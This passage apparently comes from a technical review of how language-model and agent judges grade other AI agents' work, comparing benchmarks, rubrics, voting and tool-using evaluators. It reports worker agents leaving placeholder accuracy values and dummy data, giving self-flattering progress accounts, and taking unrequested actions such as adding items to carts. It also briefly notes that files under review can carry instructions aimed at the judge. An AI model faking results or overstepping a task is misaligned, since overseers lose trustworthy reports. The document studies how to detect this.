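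Strictness also depended on the kind of work being judged. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often treated optional conditions as mandatory, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. Developers can't assume that a judge that is strict on one kind of work will be strict on another.

The strongest models often erred on different items. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between sets of errors was 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. This limited overlap is the main argument for panels of different models, though the errors are probably not independent. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all items that either judge got wrong, two judges that each erred independently on 8% of items would overlap by only about 4%.

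### Yes or no, or partly?

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting a judge answer "partly" makes it better suited to work that meets only part of a requirement. The test used 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Three commercial research agents answered the questions, and nine experts graded the 303 reports. Three models then graded the same reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

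The measure of agreement was macro F1, the average of each label's F1 score. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 with three labels and from 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating.

The judges gave three-way verdicts, and the researchers produced the two-label figures afterward by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". Merging removes every disagreement between those two labels, regardless of the judge's skill. Random guessing also scores higher with fewer labels. If the labels are equally common, it yields a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. The result shows that judges and experts disagree about what counts as "partially satisfied", but it doesn't show how much more accurate a judge becomes when it has only two options.

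Still, removing the middle label left the agents in the same order, with similar gaps between them. Gemini's agent scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%. A developer who wants credit for half-finished work can get it by splitting the requirement into two yes-or-no criteria.

The wording of the criteria had a larger effect. Adding short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised two-label agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed their meaning or emphasis. If so, the judge may have applied the new criteria correctly and still disagreed with experts who had used the original ones.

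### The price of separate calls

Judging each criterion in its own call is expensive when a rubric is long. An early example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics are trees, like those of *Mind2Web 2* but with weights instead of gates. The judge marks each leaf as met or not, and each node above takes the weighted average of its children's scores. The trees have 8,316 leaves in all, an average of more than 400 per paper.

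The PaperBench judge grades one leaf at a time. If a submission is too long to read whole, the judge first selects the most relevant files. On replication attempts that people had graded, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 at about $66 per paper, and the larger o1 reached 0.84 at about $830. A much more expensive judge may therefore add little, though both models are now old. These F1 scores can't be compared directly with RuVerBench's balanced accuracy.

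Putting several criteria in one call reduces the amount of input the judge must process. For ten criteria and a trajectory of 49,400 tokens, separate calls use almost half a million input tokens, while a single call uses about a tenth of that. Peng and colleagues found that combining criteria reduced accuracy only slightly on research reports. No model lost more than 2 points with four criteria per call, although some lost up to 6.5 points with three. On coding trajectories, the losses were severe. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in points, for four of the six judges.

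| Criteria per call, on coding | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| Three | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| Four | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| Five | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

GLM-5.1 scored 80.8% on the full coding set, so a loss of 35 points would leave it no better than chance. The exact losses are unreliable because they come from the same small subset, but every model was less accurate with four or five criteria per call. A developer who needs to make fewer calls can batch criteria for short reports and use a separate call for each criterion on long trajectories.

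Repeating a call costs more and gains less. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a developer can ask several times and take the majority. If each call is right with probability p, independently, the majority of k calls (k odd) is right with probability

P = Σ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j calls out of k. If p is 0.8, three votes raise it to 0.90 and five to 0.94. If p is 0.3, because the judge usually misreads this particular criterion, three votes lower it to 0.22 and five to 0.16.

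In RuVerBench, three votes raised the six models' coding scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points over a single vote, and five votes changed them by between −0.1 and +4.3. On research, the gains were about 1 point at most. Most models improved little beyond five votes, and GPT-OSS-120B got worse, scoring 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. This model was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the coding criteria, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. Three to five votes are a reasonable starting point, as Peng and colleagues suggest, but voting only corrects errors that the judge makes inconsistently.

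### Why benchmark authors report higher agreement

Several benchmark papers report kappas of about 0.85 to 0.93 for their own judges. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on requests that leave out details, such as booking "my usual restaurant". *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow professional procedures. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assigns long projects such as building a board game in stages. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores individual turns of an agent's work for qualities such as efficiency and whether the agent checks results.

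| Benchmark | What people graded | Kappa with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench | 100 trajectories with about five criteria each, one annotator per trajectory | 0.89 |
| SkillForgeBench | 941 yes-or-no decisions on 50 tasks, all done by one worker model | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| AgencyBench | 50 tasks, scored from 0 to 10 by four experts | 0.93 |
| ClawTrack | 50 turns from 25 tasks, 200 scores averaged over three annotators | 0.85 |

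RuVerBench's balanced accuracies can be roughly converted to kappa by assuming that judges are equally accurate on satisfied and failed items. The best judges then have a kappa of about 0.89 on research reports and 0.68 on coding trajectories, and the median model has about 0.45 on coding trajectories. The benchmark authors' figures are therefore in line with RuVerBench's best result on research reports but well above any of its results on coding trajectories.

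Newer models may explain some of the difference, since three of the four benchmarks use newer judges than RuVerBench does. The judge in SkillForgeBench is also an agent that can inspect the workspace, so its kappa does not measure the accuracy of a single call.

The criteria are probably easier too. In iPrefBench, a criterion often names the right answer, such as the restaurant, the time and the size of the party, and the judge also receives the user's profile and the details the request left out, so it mostly has to compare what appears on the screen with a known value. For SkillForgeBench, two experts split compound criteria, removed superficial ones and rewrote vague ones with explicit conditions for passing. This is good practice, but a developer who skips it and uses a model's first draft should expect a lower kappa.

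The samples are small. For one run of the judge on SkillForgeBench, Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.94. All the decisions concern work by Claude Opus 4.8, so they are little evidence of how the judge would score a weaker agent with different faults. In iPrefBench, only one person graded each trajectory, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than the judge did.

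The way researchers calculate agreement can also raise it. ClawTrack compares the judge with the average of three people's scores, which is easier to match than one person's score because individual errors partly cancel out. AgencyBench's description of its test does not specify which type of kappa it used for scores from 0 to 10. The choice makes a large difference because one type counts a 7 against an 8 as a complete disagreement, while another gives partial credit for near misses.

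Researchers who find that their judge agrees poorly with people presumably fix it before publishing. This makes for better benchmarks, but it also means that published kappas describe judges already selected for agreeing with people, on the work they were built to grade.

### How small errors add up

A developer usually wants to know whether a whole task is finished, which can depend on many verdicts. Suppose a worker has met all ten criteria on a list, and the judge correctly passes each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The judge would pass the whole list with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it would fail nearly two thirds of work that meets every criterion.

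| Chance of recognising each satisfied criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The direction of the judge's errors matters as much as their number. The next table compares three judges, each with a balanced accuracy of 90%. Each judge grades two ten-item lists, one with every criterion met and one with a single failure.

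| Judge | Recognises satisfied items | Catches failed items | Passes the perfect list | Passes the list with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 81% | 99% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Even | 90% | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| Lenient | 99% | 81% | 90% | 17% |

A pass from the strict judge is strong evidence that the work is complete, but a fail is only weak evidence that it isn't. The lenient judge passes nearly all the perfect work, along with one in six flawed lists. A developer can't tell from balanced accuracy alone which of these judges they have.

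The judge's errors affect an average score much less. The even judge would give the perfect list 9 out of 10 on average, and usually between 8 and 10.

Real errors are partly correlated. A judge that overlooks a file may wrongly fail every criterion about that file, which concentrates the errors in fewer tasks. An error also doesn't change an all-or-nothing score if the task fails another criterion anyway. In iPrefBench, the judge disagreed with people on 4.3% of criteria. If those disagreements were independent, about 20% of tasks would contain at least one, but the whole-task verdict differed in only 3% of cases. The best agent in that benchmark completed fewer than half of its tasks, so many wrong verdicts probably fell on tasks that failed other criteria anyway. As worker agents improve and more tasks are close to perfect, wrong verdicts will decide more outcomes.

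SkillForgeBench shows how a judge's errors on individual decisions can affect a published type of score, the share of tasks on which an agent follows every required step of the process. The judge disagreed with people on 3.6% and 3.4% of the 941 decisions in its two runs. According to the human grades, Claude Opus 4.8 followed every step on 20% of the 50 tasks. The judge's first run put this at 26%, a difference of three tasks, while its second run matched the human figure. The two runs had almost the same error rate, so the score depended on where the errors fell. Even the matching score doesn't prove that the judge passed the same tasks as people did, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

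Changing the judge's model had a larger effect. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced GPT-5.5 as the judge, the average share of outcome criteria that Opus 4.8 met, with the written procedure available, fell from 82.2% to 78.0%. The share of tasks on which it met all the criteria fell from 52% to 30%. Human graders had put that share at 54%, so Sonnet was much stricter than they were. The two judges ranked the three workers they both graded in the same order. A developer can therefore use such scores to compare workers under one judge, but a release rule that requires perfect work on at least half the tasks would pass Opus 4.8 under GPT-5.5 and fail it under Sonnet.

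Repeated voting reduces the problem if the errors are random. With three independent votes on each criterion, the 90%-accurate judge would pass the perfect ten-item list 75% of the time, and with five votes 92%. Those figures are optimistic, because judges repeated many of their errors in RuVerBench.

Another option is to recheck only lists that failed on a single criterion. With perfect work and the same 90% judge, 39% of lists have exactly one wrong verdict. If a person or an evaluator agent rechecked that verdict and always got it right, the share of lists for perfect work that pass would rise from 35% to 74%, with one extra check for each of the rechecked lists.

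## What does an evaluator gain by inspecting the work itself?

Repeated votes cannot help a judge that has not seen the file a requirement concerns. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge et al., ICML 2025) tested a judge that searches for the relevant file on its own.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

One DevAI task is to write a program that recognises emotions in recorded speech. One of the task's seven requirements is that the program save its accuracy in a particular text file. The judge that Zhuge and colleagues built would check this requirement in five steps.

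1. It maps the project as a graph of files, pieces of code and the dependencies between them.
2. It locates the relevant files. A language model receives the requirement and the folder structure and returns at most five file paths.
3. It reads those files. The reading module handles 33 formats, including images, video and documents.
4. If the trajectory is available, it retrieves the most recent steps in which the worker ran, loaded or saved those files, along with any error messages.
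5. It rules on the requirement. A final model call receives the requirement and the collected evidence, answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and gives a short reason that cites the evidence.

The judge follows its five steps in a fixed order, so it has less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. It still fits You and colleagues' definition, which allows a set sequence of checks. None of the steps runs the worker's program.

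An evaluator that reads a file can catch a placeholder the worker left in it. In a trajectory that Zhuge and colleagues published, the worker had to build an object detector and save its accuracy. It wrote an evaluation script that set the accuracy to 0.0, with a comment saying to replace the number with a real calculation. That script would produce a file with the right name in the right folder, which would satisfy a judge that checked only file names.

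### The DevAI experiment

The 55 DevAI tasks are small, and many of their 365 requirements have prerequisites. In the speech task, for example, a chart of the model's mistakes depends on the audio features, the model and the accuracy file. Three open-source agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with 30 minutes per task.

The three experts who graded the results were all among the paper's authors. They spent 58 hours grading individually and 28.5 person-hours reaching a consensus, 86.5 hours in total. By that consensus, GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements, OpenHands 42.9% and MetaGPT 22.1%. If a requirement counts only when its prerequisites are also met, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands fall to about 29% and MetaGPT to 6.6%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one task in full.

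A single-call judge and the evaluator agent then graded the same requirements, with and without the trajectory.

| Agreement with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call judge, no trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Evaluator agent, no trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Single-call judge, with trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Evaluator agent, with trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
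| One expert alone (average) | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The evaluator agent did about as well as one expert working alone, but less well than the majority vote of three experts. On OpenHands, the single-call judge agreed with the experts 60.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 57% it would have reached by marking every requirement as failed.

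The paper also gives the share of requirements that each judge passed, which is enough to work out both kinds of error. If A is the agreement, h the share that people passed and q the share that the judge passed, then, as shares of all requirements,

wrongly passed = (1 − A + q − h) / 2,  wrongly failed = (1 − A − q + h) / 2.

For the single-call judge on OpenHands without the trajectory, A = 0.604, q = 0.115 and h = 0.429. It wrongly passed 4.1% of all requirements and wrongly failed 35.5%. It therefore passed 7% of the unmet requirements, which is its false positive rate, and recognised only 17% of the satisfied ones. The next table gives both rates for every case, with the share of satisfied requirements recognised first and the false positive rate second.

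| Recognised / wrongly passed | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call judge, no trajectory | 58% / 8% | 25% / 2% | 17% / 7% |
| Evaluator agent, no trajectory | 81% / 9% | 91% / 22% | 89% / 8% |
| Single-call judge, with trajectory | 44% / 24% | 62% / 20% | 66% / 26% |
| Evaluator agent, with trajectory | 85% / 6% | 87% / 14% | 89% / 9% |

Without the trajectory, the evaluator agent was better only at recognising finished work. It was no better at catching failures, and on GPT-Pilot's work it was much worse, wrongly passing 22% of the failed requirements. One expert noted that GPT-Pilot often used dummy data. This may explain the errors, since code that loads dummy data can look much like code that loads real data.

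The trajectory made the single-call judge more lenient. The judge wrongly passed 20% to 26% of the failed requirements, perhaps because a trajectory includes the worker's own account of its progress. The evaluator agent, which could compare that account with the files, wrongly passed 6% to 14%.

Both judges in this experiment applied the same requirements, written in advance, so it measures the value of access to evidence. It did not test whether fixed criteria are better or worse than criteria that a judge forms for itself.

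Access to the code may not fully explain the agent's advantage. Zhuge and colleagues report that all the code in a project usually fit into one context window, so a single call could have included all of it. Some of the advantage probably came from having the few relevant files picked out.

### Which abilities helped

To find out which modules mattered, the researchers added them one at a time and measured agreement on OpenHands.

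| Module added | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ruling on the requirement only | 65.0% |
| Map of the project | 76.0% |
| Reading files | 82.2% |
| Locating the relevant files | 90.4% |
| Searching for code snippets (then removed) | 86.1% |
| Retrieving from the trajectory | 90.2% |
| Planning | 88.5% |
| Memory of earlier verdicts | 88.0% |

The researchers guess that planning made the judge's evidence less consistent by letting it choose its next action. They also guess that memory showed the judge its own earlier verdicts, so one mistaken pass could make it too lenient on later requirements. The effects are small. The judge lost about six correct verdicts with planning and about two more with memory, which could be chance. The experiment gives no reason to add either module, but it is only weak evidence that they do harm.

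The evaluator did worse with search than without it for all three methods the researchers tried. Most projects had no more than a few hundred lines of code, so there was little to search through, and the result may not hold for a large codebase.

Retrieving information from the trajectory made no difference on OpenHands but raised agreement on GPT-Pilot from 83.9% to 86.6%. The end of the trajectory was the useful part, since agreement stayed at 86.6% when the researchers cut off the beginning but fell to 82.5% when they cut off the end.

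These results come from 2024 models, small projects and a single kind of work. Two of the three experts behind the gold labels also described grading without running the code, and one wrote of "just eyeballing the code for correctness". If code looked right but crashed, the experts and the judge could both have wrongly passed it, and their shared mistake would have counted as agreement.

### Judges that can query the finished state

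Later studies cover more kinds of work. For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web research, file and database management, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the worker's actions to rebuild the final state of the system, then let the judge query it. Two models judged the same work with and without tools. The scores are F1, in percent.

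| Work under review | GPT-5 mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek V3.2, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Files and folders | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Postgres database | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| Web research, multi-step questions | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Web research, broad lists | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
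| Average | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every kind of work, and most of all on PowerPoint. This is probably because it's hard to tell from a log of clicks how a slide ends up looking, whereas database commands and their results are already text. The database gains are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-5 mini with tools reached an F1 of only 67.3. A judge that passed everything would score about 67, since Shi and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for database work.

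A stronger model can make up for some of the missing evidence. Gemini 3 Pro without tools averaged 75.1, which is better than GPT-5 mini with tools and close to DeepSeek. The researchers did not give Gemini tools because of the cost.

More inspection steps raised the scores, and the first few steps produced the largest gains. More reasoning did not raise them as reliably. GPT-5 mini improved from 72.4 to 76.0 when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, then fell to 73.8 at high effort. DeepSeek did equally well with and without explicit reasoning.

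How much an evaluator gains also depends on what its tools can access. *OpenComputer* (2026) had an agent and a hand-written program apply the same checklist to 120 computer tasks. The agent chose screenshots to inspect, while the program read the application's state directly. The program matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the agent on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the program matched 97.3% of the time and the agent 92.2%. A screenshot of a terminal shows only the last few lines of output, so the agent had to infer the rest. Better access may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison also replaced a model with a program.

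### When tools did not help

If the judge already has all the evidence, tools mainly change how it reads that evidence. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentHorizon* with recordings of people doing long computer tasks, typically about 120 steps each. They wrote the tasks in pairs that differed in one requirement, then swapped the instructions within a pair to create failures. A recording might show someone competently making a logo with a pentagon when the instruction called for a triangle.

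Direct judges received every screenshot in one call, at reduced size. Agentic judges received the same recording as files and chose which to open. Neither could interact with the live application. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest items, and the average number of tool calls and screenshots per recording across the whole benchmark.

| Model | Direct | With tools | Tool calls | Screenshots opened |
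|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 18.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 20.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Two other models scored close to chance with or without tools. The models that lost accuracy with tools inspected the least evidence. A direct judge sees all 120 screenshots, though at reduced size, while Gemma opened only one. Giving a model tools can therefore reduce the evidence it considers, unless it keeps using them.

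Lù and colleagues caution that the two conditions differ in more than tool access. The direct judges' screenshots were smaller, and some models received them four to an image. The agent software also affected scores, with Qwen 3.6 27B getting 71.6% in one program and 51.2% in another. The hard items may also have put the agentic judges at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked ones that three other open models had often misjudged while working as agents. But on the easier items too, Qwen 3.6 27B scored higher without tools (96.0%) than with them (93.6%).

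*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found no gain from running web applications to evaluate them, although this is where running the work should matter most. An agent planned tests, clicked through each application and scored it. Its scores matched the experts' choice of winner in 60.6% of 654 pairs. GPT-4.1 scored each application from its code and one screenshot, and matched the experts in 60.9%. Its agreement rose to 70.3% when it saw both applications at once, so direct comparison helped far more than adding a browser. The browsing agent used a different model, UI-TARS-1.5, so the study compares two whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of browsing.

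Li and colleagues ran a second test that explains the tie better, asking both judges in 502 cases whether a user could perform a specific action on a page. Each was right 75.1% of the time, but they tended to make opposite errors. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4.1, reading the code, passed about 44% of the features that did not work and failed 10% of those that did. The browsing agent passed about 19% of the broken features and failed 30% of the working ones, sometimes because it could not navigate the page. A developer who mainly fears undetected failures would therefore prefer the browsing agent.

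The researchers then combined the judges by passing an interactive feature if either one passed it, which raised agreement with the experts by only about one point. That rule keeps both judges' false positives. Requiring both judges to pass a feature would let fewer broken features through but reject more working ones. If the judges' errors were independent, this stricter rule would pass about 8% of the broken features and only 63% of the working ones.

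Results for chat answers were mixed. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three reasoning models that used no tools, on fixed pairs of answers. One agentic judge, which can run code, led clearly on RM-Bench, 83.7% to 73.9%. On JudgeBench, the best model without tools scored slightly higher than that judge, 67.7% to 66.7%. The other four agentic judges scored between 45% and 52% on JudgeBench, where guessing gives about 50%. The systems used different underlying models, so these figures are only a rough guide to what tools add.

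### What a grading run costs

In the DevAI experiment, the evaluator agent cost $30.58 and took 118 minutes, while the single-call judge cost $29.63 and took 11 minutes. The prices were close because the agent sent the model only selected material, which offset the cost of its extra calls. Zhuge and colleagues put the human grading at $1,297.50, or 86.5 hours at a minimum wage of $15. Experts would cost several times as much. If the agent's bill covers all three workers, as the human hours do, it comes to about 19 cents per project and 3 cents per verdict.

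Longer work costs more to inspect. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 read about half a million tokens per recording, which cost $0.40. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.66 per recording. The cheapest paid model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, cost $0.09 but was barely better than chance on the hard items. The first round of human review alone took 1.7 hours per recording.

Time may be the tighter limit. You et al. point out that the delay makes agentic judges hard to use for live moderation or for feedback during training. They also warn that a web page or file under review can contain instructions aimed at the judge, and that a judge with too many permissions can cause side effects of its own. Letting the judge work on an isolated copy, as Shi et al. did with the office tasks, limits the damage.

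### Which criteria need inspection

Criteria differ in where the evidence for them lies. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) sorted the 11 quality dimensions of a rubric for coding agents on this basis. Seven could be judged from the source code. The other four required running the program or displaying its pages: whether the code executes, whether its data are authentic, how the interface responds, and how it presents information.

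The same sorting works for other kinds of work.

| The criterion concerns | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| What a text contains | The reply states the 30-day refund deadline | The reply |
| How code is written | A named file contains the feature extraction | The source code |
| A property of a file | The images have 1080p resolution | The opened file |
| Behaviour | A user can upload a recording and get a result | The running program |
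| The state of another system | The refund reached the customer | The payment database |
| A fact about the world | The cited page gives this price | The web page |
| The worker's conduct | The worker posted only in the project's channel | The trajectory, or the channel itself |

A single call can handle the first two rows if it receives the right text. The other rows need a judge with tools, unless someone has already collected the evidence. A program that can query the state directly, as in OpenComputer, is likely to be more accurate than an agent looking at screenshots.

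Unwanted side effects are the hardest to catch, because the requested result is there and looks right. In one AgentHorizon recording, the user's project update was complete but had gone to the wrong Slack channel, which reached all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 passed it and GPT-5.5 did not. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected and correctly labelled 24% of the cases with harmful side effects, and no other judge with tools did so for more than about 12%. The judges rejected some of the remaining cases under the wrong label, so they missed fewer than these figures suggest. A judge may open every file and still not check who received a message unless a criterion mentions it.

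## Does a rubric make the verdict more accurate?

A criterion can direct a judge to evidence it would otherwise miss, such as who received a message, or to something the user never asked for. Some experiments have found large gains from rubrics, while others have found that a judge does better with no rubric than with a bad one.

The most detailed evidence about agents comes from the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that use a web browser. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft Research built it with Browserbase, a company that provides tools for developing browser agents.

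### How the Universal Verifier works

The verifier receives the user's request and a recording of the worker's run, including the actions, screenshots and final answer. It cannot visit the website. One request in the paper was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The verifier judges each run in six stages.

1. A language model writes the criteria from the request alone, without seeing the run. Here, the worker had to identify the right face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as it could without permission to complete it.
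2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. For every criterion, the verifier keeps the few highest-rated screenshots and extracts the evidence from them.
3. The verifier drops any criterion whose condition did not arise, such as what to do if the product is sold out.
4. It scores the criteria twice, once from the worker's text and actions alone and once with the screenshots. A discrepancy can reveal an invented claim. If a screenshot contradicts the worker, the verifier goes by the screenshot.
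5. It looks for side effects that no criterion anticipated. In one run, the user only wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, but the worker also put the sensor in the shopping cart.
6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls, most of them in parallel. Several judges in AgentHorizon did worse because they opened only a handful of the screenshots available to them. The verifier avoids this problem by rating every screenshot.

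### Process and outcome scores

The verifier reports a process score and an outcome score. Each criterion i is worth up to mᵢ points, of which the worker earns eᵢ. If A is the set of criteria that apply, the process score is

r = Σ eᵢ / Σ mᵢ, with both sums over the i in A.

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for finding the right product and 2 for adding it to the cart. The worker finds the product, but the site then requires a login that the user has not supplied. If the worker reports the problem, it gets 5 out of 5, a process score of 1. The outcome is still a failure because the user's cart is empty.

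The worker loses process points for choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt, but not for obstacles outside its control, such as login walls, sold-out items and closed businesses.

Conditional criteria work the same way. One user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, and wanted to be told if there were no such flights. The worker got 9 of 9 points for searching and checking availability but 1 of 4 for reporting the price, so it scored 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the verifier would have left out the price criterion and the score would have been 9/9.

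The two scores can differ widely. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 had a process score of at least 0.8 on 63.5% of tasks but achieved the user's goal on only 39.9%. Obstacles explain some of the gap, but an agent can also score 0.8 after making a mistake that causes the task to fail. A developer deciding whether to improve the agent or give it a missing password has to read the verifier's reasons as well as the two scores.

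### Faults that made the rubric worse

The early versions of the verifier also wrote rubrics, but these had faults that the researchers had to find and correct.

The most common problem in the researchers' examples is invented criteria. A user asked for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and for songs by its performers on Spotify. The early rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, none of which the user had requested. The worker scored 5/9, or 0.56, and failed. Without the three invented items, it scored 5/6, or 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.8. The researchers now instruct the model to include only what the task requires.

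Another fault was penalising one error repeatedly. In one task, the worker had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. If the next criterion had required Kirkpatrick's net worth, the worker would have lost those points too, even though it correctly looked up Timberlake's. The verifier instead scores each step by the information the worker had at that point. This makes the process score fairer and more useful for locating the mistake, though the outcome is still scored as a failure.

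The third fault came from having one model call both write the rubric and score the work against it. The model tended to write lenient criteria that the worker had already met, or criteria that described what the worker had done instead of what the user wanted. The researchers therefore separated the two steps.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that good rubric design alone produced roughly half of the improvement in kappa during development, though they call this estimate anecdotal. It comes from a series of experiments in which changes accumulated, so the share due to the rubric depends on what they had already changed. The estimate also mostly reflects the gain from improving a bad rubric rather than from adding a rubric where there was none. The first version had a kappa near zero, lower than that of the older judges without rubrics.

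### Comparison with judges that had no rubric

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two judges built for web-agent benchmarks. WebVoyager's judge reads the worker's final answer and, by default, up to the last 30 screenshots. WebJudge extracts key points from the task, selects the most relevant screenshots and reads the full list of actions, but not the final answer. The researchers classify both judges as working without a rubric, although WebJudge's key points resemble a short one.

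In the paper's abstract, the Universal Verifier has a false positive rate near zero, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge. But WebVoyager's judge used GPT-4o and WebJudge used o4-mini, while the Universal Verifier used the newer GPT-5.2. The researchers also reran both older judges with GPT-5.2 and ran the Universal Verifier with the older models. The table compares outcome verdicts on the same 140 runs, with the same model in each row.

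| Model | Judge without a rubric | Its kappa | Its false positive rate | Universal Verifier's kappa | Universal Verifier's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 0.53 | 36% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 0.59 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 0.43 | 10% | 0.64 | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 0.33 | 7% | 0.64 | 1% |

The Universal Verifier's kappa is higher in every row, so its advantage on that measure does not depend on a better model. But the drop in false positives came mostly from GPT-5.2, not from the verifier's design. Changing the model alone cut the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge from 45% to 10%, while the Universal Verifier still passed 36% of failures when it ran on GPT-4o.

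The newer model also made the older judges reject more successful runs. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge rejected 44% of them and WebJudge rejected 57%. The Universal Verifier rejected 32%, which is still a lot for a developer who wants to count successes.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the rubric, because the Universal Verifier also selects screenshots differently, scores the work twice and makes many more model calls. Rosset and colleagues credit its screenshot scoring in one passage and the combination of rubric, double scoring and outcome check in another. They did not test the verifier with only the rubric removed.

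The Universal Verifier's strictness matters when comparing workers. WebVoyager's own judge passed 90.6% of the GPT-5 agent's runs on that benchmark and 74.6% of those by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. The Universal Verifier passed 71.0% and 37.9%, which widened the gap between the workers from 16 points to 33. Its error rates probably also differ between the two workers. In the test on 140 runs, all by Fara-7B, it recognised only 68% of successes and passed almost no failures. At those rates it could not have passed 71% of the GPT-5 agent's runs, so it must have recognised a larger share of that agent's successes.

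### How independent were the human labels?

The 140 runs are a weak test of the verifier because the researchers also used them to develop it. The researchers therefore had outside annotators, managed by Browserbase, label 106 other runs by Fara-7B. The two sets make up CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome.

On the second set, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.58 for outcomes, compared with 0.36 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.31 for WebJudge, all using GPT-5.2. Its false positive rate was 8%, compared with 28% and 26%. Its lead in balanced accuracy was smaller, at about 80% compared with 77% and 73%, because it missed 31% of the successes, while WebVoyager's judge missed only 18%. Roughly five in six of these runs were failures, so a judge that seldom passes a failure scores well on kappa.

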